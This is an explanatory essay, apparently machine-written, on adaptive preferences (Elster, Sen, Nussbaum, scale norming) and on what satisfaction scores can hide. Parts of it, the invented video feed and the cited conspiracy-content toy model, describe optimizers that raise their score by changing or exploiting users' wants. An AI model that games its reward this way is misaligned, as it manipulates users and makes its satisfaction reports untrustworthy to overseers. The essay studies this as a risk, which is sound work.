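# Making people content by changing what they want

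## What does it mean to content people by changing what they want?

How satisfied people are depends partly on how well their circumstances fit their wants. The fit can improve because their circumstances improve, as when a tenant who wants a quieter flat finds one, or because their wants change, as when the tenant stops minding the noise. Philosophers and psychologists have long written about the second kind of contentment, mostly as something that people bring about in themselves or that hardship brings about in them. It is now a practical matter too, because institutions score how satisfied people are, and many computer systems that pick what people watch or read adjust themselves to raise such a score. A change in users' wants can raise it just as a better service can, and sometimes for less money.

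In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reproduced in part on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), the American psychologist William James proposed that self-esteem equals success divided by "pretensions", meaning what a person has set out to be. James had staked everything on being a psychologist, so it mortified him to meet people who knew more psychology than he did, while his ignorance of Greek did not trouble him at all. By his formula, self-esteem rises when success grows or when pretensions shrink. James counted giving up a pretension "as blessed a relief" as fulfilling it. His mostly cheerful examples include Bostonians who would be happier if they could admit that symphonies bored them, and people who stop striving to be young or slender. Self-esteem is narrower than satisfaction, and the fraction is not a measurement, since nobody has a unit for pretensions. But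 the idea that a person can gain either by achieving more or by wanting less applies to satisfaction too.

In *Is Happiness Having What You Want, Wanting What You Have, or Both?*, psychologists Jeff Larsen and Amie McKibban tested whether having what you want is separate from wanting what you have. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they asked undergraduates which of 52 possessions, such as a car, a stereo or a bed, they owned, how much they wanted the ones they owned, and how much they wanted the ones they lacked. The two measures were only loosely correlated, and students who scored higher on either tended to be happier. These correlations, which cover only students and their belongings, fit the idea that making someone want their old car more would make them happier, but they don't show that it would.

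Satisfaction also depends on more than the fit between what people want and what they have. In *Life-satisfaction is more a matter of feeling-well than having-what-you-want*, Kainulainen, Saari and Veenhoven (2018) argue that people judge their life as a whole by both how well they feel most of the time and whether life has brought them what they want, and that feeling well counts for more. A method that changes only wants therefore acts on one part of a life-satisfaction score. It has more effect on narrower scores, such as a rating of today's film.

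### The basic terms

A preference is what a person wants or ranks above other options. It differs from a belief, which is what the person takes to be true, and from a feeling, such as amusement. Someone may prefer to watch a serious documentary, believe that it is two hours long, and still laugh more at a slapstick clip.

Measured satisfaction is any score that stands in for how well a person's wants are met, such as a survey answer, a star rating, a click, or the minutes someone spends watching. Some surveys ask directly how well people's wants are met. One, which the World Database of Happiness lists among its *Correlational findings*, asked 462 adults in British Columbia, "How satisfied are you with the gap between what you have and want". Their answers averaged 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7 over three yearly rounds. A respondent who moves from 4 to 6 may have got more or may have come to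 want less, and the score is the same either way.

An optimizer is any process that compares possible actions and keeps the ones that raise a score. A company that tries two versions of its home page and keeps the better-rated one is an optimizer, and so is a college that drops the courses students rate lowest. The optimizers that matter most here are learning systems, especially those built with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. The feedback in reinforcement learning is almost always a single number, called the reward, according to Gureckis Lab's teaching page *intro to rl*.

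The reward function is the rule that produces this number by scoring what the system does, and training pushes the score up. In an example from lecture slides by Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college in Indiana, the system loses 0.04 points with each step and gets either plus 1 or minus 1 at the end of the task, so wandering about lowers its score. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Training changes the policy but usually leaves the reward function as its designers wrote it.

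The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards training takes into account. A system with a horizon of one step, which counts only the immediate reward, is called myopic. The Rose-Hulman slides point out that a situation with a low immediate reward can still be good if it leads to a high reward later. Training can favour going through such a situation only if the horizon is long enough to include the later reward.

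### A feed that runs for 100 days

An invented example shows how these parts fit together. A video feed shows one user one item a day for 100 days. The user values a well-made documentary at 10 points. Documentaries are costly, and the feed can supply one on only 30 of the 100 days, spread evenly. Cheap filler, which the user values at 4 points, is available every day. Each evening the user honestly rates the day's item at what it is worth to them that evening, and the reward function adds up the ratings.

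If the feed shows a documentary whenever it has one and filler otherwise, the total is 30 × 10 + 70 × 4 = 580.

Now suppose the feed shows filler every day, even when it could show a documentary. For the first 20 days, the user rates the filler at 4. The user's tastes then adapt to what is on offer, and from day 21 the user values filler at 9 and a documentary at 3. (Real tastes would change gradually, but a single jump simplifies the arithmetic.) The total is 20 × 4 + 80 × 9 = 800.

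| What the feed shows | Total, by the user's tastes on each day | Total, by the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries on 30 days, filler on 70 | 580 | 580 |
| Filler on all 100 days | 800 | 400 |

Measured satisfaction is 38 percent higher with filler alone, but judged by the user's day 1 tastes, the same 100 days are worth 31 percent less. Both figures are correct. The ratings are sincere, and the user does value filler at 9 on day 60, so a more careful survey would not find a mistake.

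Changing the user's tastes raises the feed's score largely because what the user originally wanted is scarce or expensive to supply. If the feed could supply a documentary every day, it would earn 100 × 10 = 1,000 points with the user's original tastes, more than the 800 it earns by changing them. The new taste also fits the supply, much as in the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, which the philosopher Jon Elster made a standard example. After day 20, showing a documentary would lower the score even when one is available, since it would earn 3 points on a day that could otherwise earn 9.

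The total does not show how the feed reached it. A feed that somehow found documentaries for 67 of the 100 days, for a user whose tastes never changed, would score 67 × 10 + 33 × 4 = 802, which is almost the same. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) states the general problem for AI: if success means satisfying the preferences people express, the definition cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape what they come to want. In the feed example, the missing information is the right-hand column of the table, which can only be filled in by someone who knows what the user valued at the start.

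The length of time that the score covers matters as much as the tastes do. Let T be the number of days that count, with T at least 20. The mixed feed earns 5.8 points a day on average, or 5.8T in all. The filler feed earns 80 points in the first 20 days and 9 a day afterwards, which comes to 80 + 9(T − 20) = 9T − 100. Filler alone therefore wins when

9T − 100 > 5.8T, that is, when T > 31.25.

So changing the user's tastes gives a higher total only from day 32 on. On day 20 the filler feed is 36 points behind the mixed feed, 80 to 116. It then gains 3.2 points a day and catches up in a little over eleven days. A team that compared 30-day totals would see 174 for the mixed feed and 170 for filler, and would keep the documentaries. If it compared 90-day totals, it would see 522 for the mixed feed and 710 for filler, and would choose filler. The user, the videos and the rating scale are the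 same in both cases.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model with the same pattern, in which a system can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. Bob rates the content at −100 at first, but seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. Over two steps the ratings sum to zero. From the third step on, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone, provided that each step is scored by his tastes at that moment.

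Neither example proves that a short horizon is safe. A myopic feed leaves the invented user's preferences alone only because changing them would lower the score at first. On any day when a documentary is available, it scores 10 and the alternative scores 4. If the content that changes people is also what they rate highest today, a one-day horizon gives no protection.

### Deception, direct pleasure and persuasion

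A score can also rise because people believe something false. If the feed labelled filler as documentary and the user believed it, the ratings would go up, then fall again when the user learned the truth. When the user's wants change instead, there is no false belief to correct, because the user knows what filler is and likes it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. When people learn new facts, their view of what is useful to them changes, and an AI system can handle that by aiming at what they would want if they were better informed. This approach no longer works when the informed preferences themselves change. In practice, beliefs and wants often change together. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that raises a woman's satisfaction by soothing her worries about unhealthy food, which might alter her beliefs about the risk, her anxiety and her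 wants at the same time. Their formal model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in one "cognitive state", which simplifies the mathematics but hides the difference between misleading her and changing what she cares about.

Wireheading, named after experiments with electrodes in the brain, is the direct stimulation of pleasure. It changes how a person feels but can leave their wants unchanged. Someone under such stimulation may feel wonderful and still say, when asked, that they want to be reading a novel. In the feed example, the user's ranking of filler and documentary changes, but the user need not feel great pleasure.

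A system's score can also rise because it exploits people's weaknesses, without changing their wants or beliefs. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) models a service that picks one video a day and succeeds when the user watches to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, appeal to the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliff-hangers, exert an irrational pull. A system that had information about both sets got its simulated user to finish the video about 77 percent of the time, while a system that always picked the video the user would prefer managed about 46 percent. The simulated user's preferences never changed, and the difference came from exploiting the irrational pulls.

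Ordinary persuasion is harder to exclude, because it does change what people want. A friend who talks someone into trying opera gives reasons, or an experience, that the person can weigh and reject, and the person usually knows they are being persuaded. The invented feed gives no reasons and changes what people want by withholding the alternative. Many cases, including advertising, fall in between. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change as such from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation, so the fact that a preference changed does not settle whether anyone did wrong.

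The familiar picture of a whole society contented in this way comes from Huxley's *Brave New World*. The director of a state hatchery tells his students that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny", and the World Controller later boasts that people "never want what they can't get". When something goes wrong, they take soma, a drug that acts directly on feelings and so is closer to wireheading than conditioning is.

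Planners in the novel condition people deliberately, but the feed can change what its user wants without anyone planning it. Its reward function only adds up the ratings and has no term for the user's tastes. If some versions of the feed happen to run long stretches of filler, and the team keeps whichever version has the highest total after 100 days, it will keep the versions that changed the user. Everyone involved may sincerely believe that they are giving people what they want, and the ratings will support that belief. Franklin and colleagues describe preference change as an externality, a side effect that a system's makers don't count, because recommender systems are designed to affect behaviour and change what people want in the process. We would need evidence from real feeds and chatbots to know whether they have changed their users this way, but the calculation about an invented user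 does show that a team can't excuse such a change by saying nobody intended it.

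## What are adaptive preferences?

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to the available options. The term in this sense comes from Jon Elster, whose essay "Sour grapes" appeared in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. He returned to the subject in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). His model is the fox in the fable of the sour grapes.

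Elster used the fox to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one with the greatest total welfare, often understood as people getting what they want. Suppose a utilitarian has to decide who may eat the grapes. The fox doesn't want them, so keeping him away doesn't reduce total welfare. That conclusion looks wrong. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only when he became convinced that he would never get them, so his indifference can hardly justify excluding him.

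Suppose a second fox has often eaten grapes from a low vine and never liked them. He really does lose nothing by being kept away from them. Both foxes would give the same answer to a survey about grapes and differ only in their histories.

### Elster's distinctions

Several other processes bring wants and options into line, and Elster thought they differed in their ethical significance. One is learning. He took from Sen the case of a farm worker who earns less than a factory worker but prefers the countryside. If the worker moves to the city, he may come to prefer it, perhaps because he has found out what city life is like or merely because he has got used to it.

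To tell these apart, Elster considered what happens when the worker goes back. A preference based on learning should survive the return, because he still knows what he learned. If he had only resigned himself to the city, his old preference for the countryside should come back. For the fox, the test is to lower the vine and see whether he wants grapes again. Elster did not think a lasting change proved learning, because addiction also changes people in ways that returning to the old situation doesn't undo.

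The result matters because a utilitarian can account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. But if the worker simply prefers wherever he is living, the utilitarian can't use his rankings to decide where he should live. Elster considered a policy of letting everyone experiment with alternatives, but he worried that it would harm their character. He thought people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose with more information but have less substance as persons.

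In the invented video feed, whose user came to prefer filler to documentaries, the test would be to bring the documentaries back for a while and see whether the user's old taste returned. That would lower the score at first, so a team that cares only about the total score has a reason never to run the test.

Precommitment, in which people deliberately limit their own options, can look like adaptation from outside. Elster says some people marry to create a barrier against leaving each other on a whim. They restrict their choices because they already want to stay, whereas in adaptation the restriction comes first and produces the want. A couple's precommitment can turn into adaptation if the marriage later sustains a preference that would otherwise have faded.

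Manipulation is deliberately shaping what another person wants. The sociologist Steven Lukes, whom Elster quotes, wrote that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster doubted that rulers can do this on purpose, a point he took from the historian Paul Veyne. He thought the ruled become content because they need relief from the pain of continuing to want what they can't get, and that the benefit to rulers is a side effect.

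The user's own mind does the adapting, as the fox's does, but the user's options are narrow because a team kept the version of the feed that scored best. The feed therefore fits neither description neatly. Veyne's doubt is about rulers who aim to make people content, so it doesn't cover this case.

In character planning, a person notices their frustration, understands where it comes from and sets out to change their own wants, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers advise. Adaptation happens without the person noticing. Elster thought the results often differ too. People who adapt usually belittle what is out of reach, and often go so far that they want less than they could get, while people who plan try to see more good in what is within reach. In an imperfect marriage, for example, adaptation might lead a man to dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, while character planning might lead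 him to cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. These are only tendencies, and Elster thought that in general the two can be told apart only by how the want came about.

Wishful thinking changes a person's beliefs about their situation but not what they want. An employee who misses a promotion may wrongly decide that her bosses fear her ability, which is wishful thinking, or she may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what she values. The fox in the sour grapes fable is a doubtful case of adaptive preference because, in La Fontaine's French version, he calls the grapes too green, a belief he could disprove by tasting one.

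### A condition on rankings

Since direct evidence about how a want formed is usually unavailable, Elster tentatively proposed a condition that needs only a person's rankings. Take two sets of available options, A and B, and write P for "strictly prefers". The person's preferences count as autonomous only if there is no pair of options x and y such that

x P y when the available set is A, and y P x when the available set is B.

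Elster allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference, but not a strict preference to reverse. He gives the example of a free civilian who ranks freedom above being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner above being a camp guard. Once he is in the camp, where freedom is no longer available, he comes to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. Two of his preferences have reversed, because he used to rank both freedom and being a prisoner above being a guard. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with a truly Stoic mastery of self.

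The feed's user fails this condition because their ranking reversed. But the condition is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The farm worker who learns that he likes the city also reverses a strict preference, and nothing seems wrong with that. A fox who goes from loving grapes to not caring about them passes, although he may simply have given up. It is better to treat a reversal as a warning sign and look at how the preference changed.

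Elster also argued that if someone wants to do something, is free to do it and knows she is free not to, then necessity didn't shape her want, though other discreditable influences may have. If people want many things they can't have, that is also some evidence that their wants don't simply follow their options. But Elster admitted that he had no definition of an autonomous want. He could list ways in which wants go wrong, and he couldn't say that a want free of all these faults was autonomous.

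### When better lives lower the score

Elster's main argument about policy concerns the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that industry raised people's wants faster than it could meet them. The numbers below are invented but fit his assumptions. Each is society's total welfare.

| | Pre-industrial life | Early industry | Richer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 8 |
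| By industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose that before industrialization, people rate their lives 10 and want none of the available alternatives. Afterwards they rate their lives 6 and are frustrated, because they can imagine a life they would rate 9. Yet they wouldn't go back, because their new wants would lead them to rate the old life only 3.

An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only rankings, can't say which life is better, because people prefer the old life before their wants change and the new one afterwards. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of welfare, must recommend pre-industrial life, because welfare is 10 there and 6 after industrialisation. Elster found this unacceptable. He thought a small loss of welfare doesn't always outweigh a large gain in autonomy, and that nobody wants to solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers".

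Here people's wants grow and the score drops by 40 percent, the reverse of the invented feed, where the user's wants shrank and the score rose. In both cases the score moves opposite to what Elster cared about.

A convinced utilitarian could accept that the contented villagers really were better off. Elster's reply rests on an intuition, and he doesn't say how much welfare autonomy is worth. He also found a gap in his own argument. The wartime study *The American Soldier* found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in services where it was more likely. One explanation is that frequent promotion gave them unrealistic hopes. If industrial workers were frustrated for the same reason, a utilitarian could set their frustration aside as the product of a false belief, without appealing to autonomy. Elster had two replies but said he was not fully confident in either.

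### Sen: what a score leaves out

Sen, an economist and philosopher, was concerned with people who have very little. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that what is feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Sen wrote that a person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still rank high in happiness if he or she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

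Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 percent of the widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent". Because widows were a badly deprived group, Sen took the gap as a sign of how little they had come to expect, not as evidence that they were healthier. The answers can't show whether the widows had stopped noticing poor health, judged it by a lower standard or thought it wrong to complain. They are also only indirect evidence about wants, because they concern health.

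Sen objects that utility leaves out information about people's lives. In the introduction to their volume, Sen and Williams explain that a utilitarian judging a society reduces everything about each person to one number, then adds the numbers into a single total. They write that people then matter only as individual petrol tanks matter in an analysis of national petrol consumption. Hunger, fear and lack of schooling count only if they lower someone's number, and they may barely lower it for a person who has adapted to them. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen applies the point to households and disputes that a person's well-being is the same as fulfilling the interests that person perceives.

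His alternative, the capability approach, is to judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person actually achieves, such as being well nourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. An undernourished woman lacks that capability even if she says she is content.

### Nussbaum: what people are owed

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew her cases from India. Jayamma, a brick worker, did heavier work than men for less pay and accepted this as the way things were. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband and thought of abuse as part of a woman's lot. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they didn't consider themselves malnourished and hadn't protested. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand clean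 water, electricity and a health visitor.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and practical reason, as the foundation for basic political principles. Historically, many people have preferred not to grant women these capabilities, and many women themselves have not wanted some of them. Nussbaum acknowledges that her list goes against both sets of preferences.

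Nussbaum responds to the charge of paternalism by saying that the political goal is capability, not functioning. A government must make sure a woman can go to school or see a doctor, but she may still decline. Nussbaum concedes that this only partly answers the charge, because her idea of choice involves critical reasoning and many people don't live that way.

Adaptation is also a problem for the capability approach. Robeyns points out that if a community votes on which capabilities matter, people who have learned to aim low may leave out the ones they think they'll never have. Someone may also pass up an opportunity because she believes it isn't for people like her, and an observer who respects choice will count this as a free decision. The social scientist Tania Burchardt found signs of this in the 1970 British Cohort Study, where past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds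 who could stay in full-time education did so.

Researchers can also see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that outsiders may mistake a real obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. For example, a woman may turn down a distant school because she knows the road is dangerous. David Clark, writing on development studies, found only limited support for the adaptation argument, so a poor person saying she is content doesn't prove that her wants have adapted.

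### Where they disagree

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum would judge some cases differently. The feed's user probably has enough to eat, and no list of central capabilities is likely to include good documentaries, so Nussbaum's argument gives little reason to object to what happened. Sen's argument gives a reason to distrust the user's ratings, but there is no sign of serious deprivation. Elster's objection applies in full because it depends on how the taste changed. It would also apply to a rich person's sour grapes.

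A widow who calmly and deliberately trains herself to want less food is a harder case for Elster, since this kind of character planning can leave her autonomy intact. Sen would still count her as undernourished if she can't get enough to eat, and Nussbaum would say that her society owes her the chance to eat properly, whatever she has taught herself to want. Elster is concerned with autonomy, Sen with the facts that utility leaves out, and Nussbaum with justice. Later writers, including Khader, have tried to combine these concerns into a single criterion for bad adaptation.

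For anyone who uses satisfaction as a target, though, their arguments all imply that a high score is weak evidence that people are well served unless someone also checks which options they had, how they came to want what they want, and what condition they are in. If an official had ranked the villages of Andhra Pradesh by satisfaction, the programme that led women to demand clean water could have counted as a failure.

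## How can satisfaction scores rise when nothing has improved?

Suppose a man who loves gardening rates his life 7 out of 10. He falls ill, has to stop gardening, and a month later rates his life 4. Two years later he is just as ill and still can't garden, but he rates it 7 again. At least three different changes could have brought the score back up.

A man whose illness keeps him out of his garden may rate his life higher than he did a month into the illness, even though his health is no better. His feelings may have adjusted, so that the illness distresses him less, although he would still rather be in the garden. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. He may instead feel as low as before but use the scale differently, rating the same feeling a 7 because his idea of the best life open to him is now more modest. Economists call this rescaling or scale norming. Or his wants may have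 changed, because he took up reading and now cares about it more than he ever cared about the garden.

All three histories produce the ratings 7, 4 and 7, so his answers to a single life-satisfaction question can't show which one happened. But the histories differ in what else he would say and do.

| What changed | How he compares his life now with his life before the illness | What he does if he recovers |
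|---|---|---|
| His feelings | About as good | Goes back to the garden |
| His use of the scale | Worse | Goes back, and feels much better |
| His wants | Depends on whether he judges the past by his old wants or his new ones | Keeps reading |

Real cases mix these changes. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) retells the case of a chemotherapy patient who told researchers that illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he couldn't garden at all, and he answered "a little", because he was reading instead. Fabian points out that the man clearly preferred gardening when he could do both, but may have discovered that he enjoyed reading. One change can also cause another. People who practise gratitude lower the standard by which they judge their lives, which can make them feel better.

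### Asking people to look back

Health researchers use the term response shift when the meaning of patients' answers changes over the course of an illness. They divide it into recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes recalibration as a change in the respondent's internal standard of measurement. In reprioritization, different things come to matter most to the patient. In reconceptualization, the patient redefines what is being asked about, such as health. Recalibration is another name for rescaling, and reprioritization is the closest of the three to a change in wants.

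Researchers usually look for recalibration with the then-test. They ask patients to rate an earlier state again and compare the answer with the original rating. If the gardener rated his first bad month 4 at the time but now rates it 7, the gap suggests that his scale has moved. To look for changed priorities, researchers check whether one part of life, such as mobility, now counts for less in the overall score.

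*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* cites a review of 101 studies published up to 2016, of which 96 found some response shift. Recalibration appeared in 82, reprioritization in 20 and reconceptualization in four. Reprioritization may be more common than this count, because researchers mostly detect it with one specialised statistical method. Fabian also cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which the effects were generally small and differed in direction.

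The then-test relies on memory, which can be systematically wrong. Fabian describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ross gave students a study-skills course that had no effect on their skills. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 at the end remembered having been a 4 at the start, because they assumed the course had worked. A researcher using the then-test alone would have concluded that the students' scale had changed.

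A New Zealand visa lottery for Tongans gives somewhat better evidence. The winners who migrate earn considerably more. Stillman and colleagues, whose study Fabian uses as his main illustration, asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ladder running from the poorest people to the richest. The migrants placed themselves no higher than the people who had stayed behind, yet said they were 0.75 rungs above where they had been in Tonga. Their incomes had risen, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In his own surveys, Fabian asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, and compared the line with their numerical ratings. He reports widespread scale norming and finds errors of memory an unconvincing explanation, though the drawings also rely on memory.

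### How far people adapt

To find out whether people get used to an event, researchers need ratings from the same people before and after it. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty yearly rounds of a German survey, with more than 130,000 observations, to compare each person's ratings across years. The study could not rule out that people adapted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff. The rise in satisfaction from marriage peaked around the wedding and then faded, even for couples who stayed together.

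Unemployment was different. On a scale from 0 to 10, men in their first year without work rated their lives 0.76 points lower than they otherwise would have. The gap was 0.67 in the fourth year, 0.85 in the fifth and 0.52 after that. Women's ratings fell less, by 0.53 in the first year, and their later estimates are uncertain because few women stayed unemployed that long.

Men already rated their lives 0.27 points lower in the year before they lost their jobs, so a researcher who used that year as the baseline would understate the damage and overstate any recovery.

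Studies of the same events sometimes produce different results. In the German study, the effect of widowhood had largely gone after two years. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, the psychologist Richard Lucas, who co-authored that study with Clark, found in other work that people take about seven years to adapt to the death of a spouse and about two to adapt to marriage, and that people who divorce do not, on average, return to their earlier level. Unemployment does lasting harm in both sets of results.

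Disability is the most disputed case. In a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents rated their lives significantly lower than the comparison group did. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the study, despite its reputation, does not show that such people are as happy as anyone else.

Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel in which people rated their lives from 1 to 7. People without disabilities averaged 5.28. Those too disabled to work but able to do everyday things such as climbing stairs averaged 4.69, and those who couldn't manage at least one such task averaged 4.05. To measure adaptation, they tested whether disability lowered ratings less for people who had been disabled longer. They estimate that people recover about half the loss in moderate cases and about 30 percent in severe ones.

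Lucas used the same data sets and concluded that people essentially do not adapt to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee find adaptation mainly when they compare each person only with his or her own past, so they think the difference comes from statistical method, though they say they can't be certain. In both analyses recovery is incomplete, which limits how content people become merely by living with a loss.

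Oswald and Powdthavee also conclude from their finding that a court trying to restore an injured person's original well-being would award less as the person adapted. An insurer would therefore save money whenever a claimant learned to bear the injury. Sen's objection to judging deprived people by their contentment applies here too, because the claimant's body is no better than it was.

The size of such a payment is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that people treat the steps of a rating scale as equally large. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this assumption and found that it nearly holds. They then recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates under slightly uneven steps. The direction of an effect on well-being usually stayed the same, but the extra income needed to make up for unemployment changed substantially. They did not examine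 whether a 7 this year means what a 7 meant last year.

### Rescaling in national happiness

Economists have long argued about this question because of the Easterlin paradox, in which income has grown for decades in many countries while average life satisfaction has stayed flat. The economist Richard Easterlin explained this with the hedonic treadmill, on which people's aspirations rise with their incomes and leave them no more satisfied. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) explores the alternative that people do become more satisfied but grade their lives more strictly.

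They write the reported score as

reported = (felt − k) / d,

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up and d is how much the scale has stretched. If d goes from 1 to 1.1, someone who feels an 8 reports 7.3. The formula also works in the direction that matters for cheap contentment. If the best life a person can imagine shrinks so that d is 0.9, a feeling of 6.3 is enough for a 7.

To estimate how far the scale had moved, Prati and Senik used American polls from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate both their current lives and their lives five years earlier. The average rating was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964. But people in 1964 rated their lives of five years before at 5.92, which is 0.66 points below the 1959 average. Prati and Senik subtract 0.12 for faulty memory, a figure they got by interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart. If the remaining 0.54 comes from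 an upward shift in the scale, the 1964 rating equals 7.35 on the 1959 scale, and satisfaction rose by 0.77 points in five years instead of the 0.23 in the raw ratings.

Chaining such corrections together to 2008, they find that Americans' underlying satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale shifted, or grew about two and a half times if it stretched. They think both figures are too high, because the correction assumes that people don't adapt at all. Taking the raw ratings at face value assumes that people don't rescale at all, and they expect the true change to lie between the raw and corrected figures.

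In some cases, the same method shows that ratings held steady or rose while life got worse. Germans rated their lives higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in the years before it. When surveyed again in 2022, they remembered 2020 as significantly worse than those earlier years. In France, 2020 was among the happiest years on record by the raw ratings, but satisfaction fell after the correction, because the scale had shrunk by about 3 percent or shifted down by 0.23 points. Ukrainians gave their lives the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but Prati and Senik estimate that their satisfaction had dropped by almost two points.

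These corrections depend on people remembering as accurately over five years as over two weeks. Prati and Senik tested this with income, which respondents can't rescale, and found that people misremembered it by about the same amount after one year as after two. But Ross's students misremembered because they had a theory about how they had changed, and people hardly have time to form such a theory in two weeks. Easterlin thinks people answering retrospective questions recall their old circumstances and judge them by their current aspirations.

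Prati and Senik offer further support from a British panel, where their corrected measure had correlations of 0.53 to 0.60 with people's own statements that life had got better or worse, compared with 0.34 for raw changes in ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people rated their past satisfaction and said whether life had got better or worse in the same interview, so a mistaken memory would affect both answers. Stronger evidence is that 42 percent of the Americans they asked felt that their idea of the best possible life had risen in five years, and 20 percent felt that it had fallen.

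Prati and Senik describe rescaling and the treadmill as "observationally equivalent", meaning that either could produce the same series of ratings. Even a perfect correction for rescaling would only separate what people report from how satisfied they are. It would not show whether their wants had changed, because the treadmill model explains satisfaction by both aspirations that rise with income and feelings that fade, and only the first is a change in wants.

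### When disabled people rate their lives highly

People without a serious disability often expect life with one to be much worse than disabled people say it is. Oswald and Powdthavee describe a study in which Riis and colleagues recorded the moods of dialysis patients as they went about their days, and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. The researchers took this as a sign that the patients had adapted. Because the patients reported their moods at the time, the result is less likely to come from a lowered idea of the best possible life.

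People who attribute the high ratings to adaptation assume that outsiders were roughly right about the loss, so that the ratings need explaining. Many disabled people reject this and say that they know something outsiders don't. A sighted person who imagines going blind tends to think about the moment they lose their sight and overlook the years of work, friendship and routine that follow. Oswald and Powdthavee themselves note that people are poor at predicting their own feelings, so there is little reason to use an outsider's guess as the standard.

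The gradual recovery in the panel studies fits both readings. A woman whose ratings climb in the years after an injury may be getting used to a worse life, or she may be learning to live well with a different body. The initial drop is harder to explain away, because she has lived both ways and rates her life lower afterwards, and at least half of the drop remains. But Oswald and Powdthavee counted only people whose disability kept them from working, and being out of work can lower ratings for years by itself. Their figures provide little evidence about disabled people who have jobs, and none about people disabled from birth, who have no earlier rating to compare.

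### Ratings as a target for training

In the invented video feed, the user's rating of filler rose from 4 to 9 because the example assumed that their tastes had changed. A team with real ratings couldn't assume that. The same 9, and so the same reward, could come from a user who is no longer irritated by filler or from one who has stopped expecting anything better and now gives a 9 to the best the feed ever shows.

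The panel studies suggest that a system scored on life satisfaction could not rely on time alone to reconcile people to unemployment or severe disability. They give less reason to think the same is true of narrower scores, such as satisfaction with an evening's viewing. If people get used to a marriage within a few years, they can probably get used to worse programs, although none of these studies tested that.

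The team could tell a changed scale from changed tastes by having the user rate a documentary and a piece of filler on the same evening. A user whose tastes have changed will rate the filler higher, while one who has only become a more generous grader will still rate the documentary higher, because moving or stretching a scale never reverses the order of two things rated on it. Asking the user to look back is easier, since the feed doesn't have to supply another documentary, but a user who has come to prefer filler may remember the documentaries as dull.

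## Which changes in what people want are objectionable?

Even if the same-evening comparison confirms that the feed's user now prefers filler, the team still can't tell whether it has done anything wrong. People's wants change throughout their lives and most of the changes bother nobody, so a rule against all of them would also forbid the ordinary changes that come with growing up.

Philosophers have proposed testing for objectionable changes either procedurally, by how the person came to have the preference, or substantively, by whether what they want is good for them. Elster's complaint about the fox was procedural, while Nussbaum's list of central capabilities provides a substantive standard.

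Five cases show how the tests differ. The fox stops wanting grapes he can't reach. A woman thinks she deserves less food than her brothers and doesn't want more. A man becomes disabled as an adult and, after some years, prefers his new life to his old one. A student who found difficult modern music ugly comes to love it after a year of listening. The feed's user comes to prefer filler to documentaries. All five are sincere about what they now want.

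### Influences that have to stay hidden

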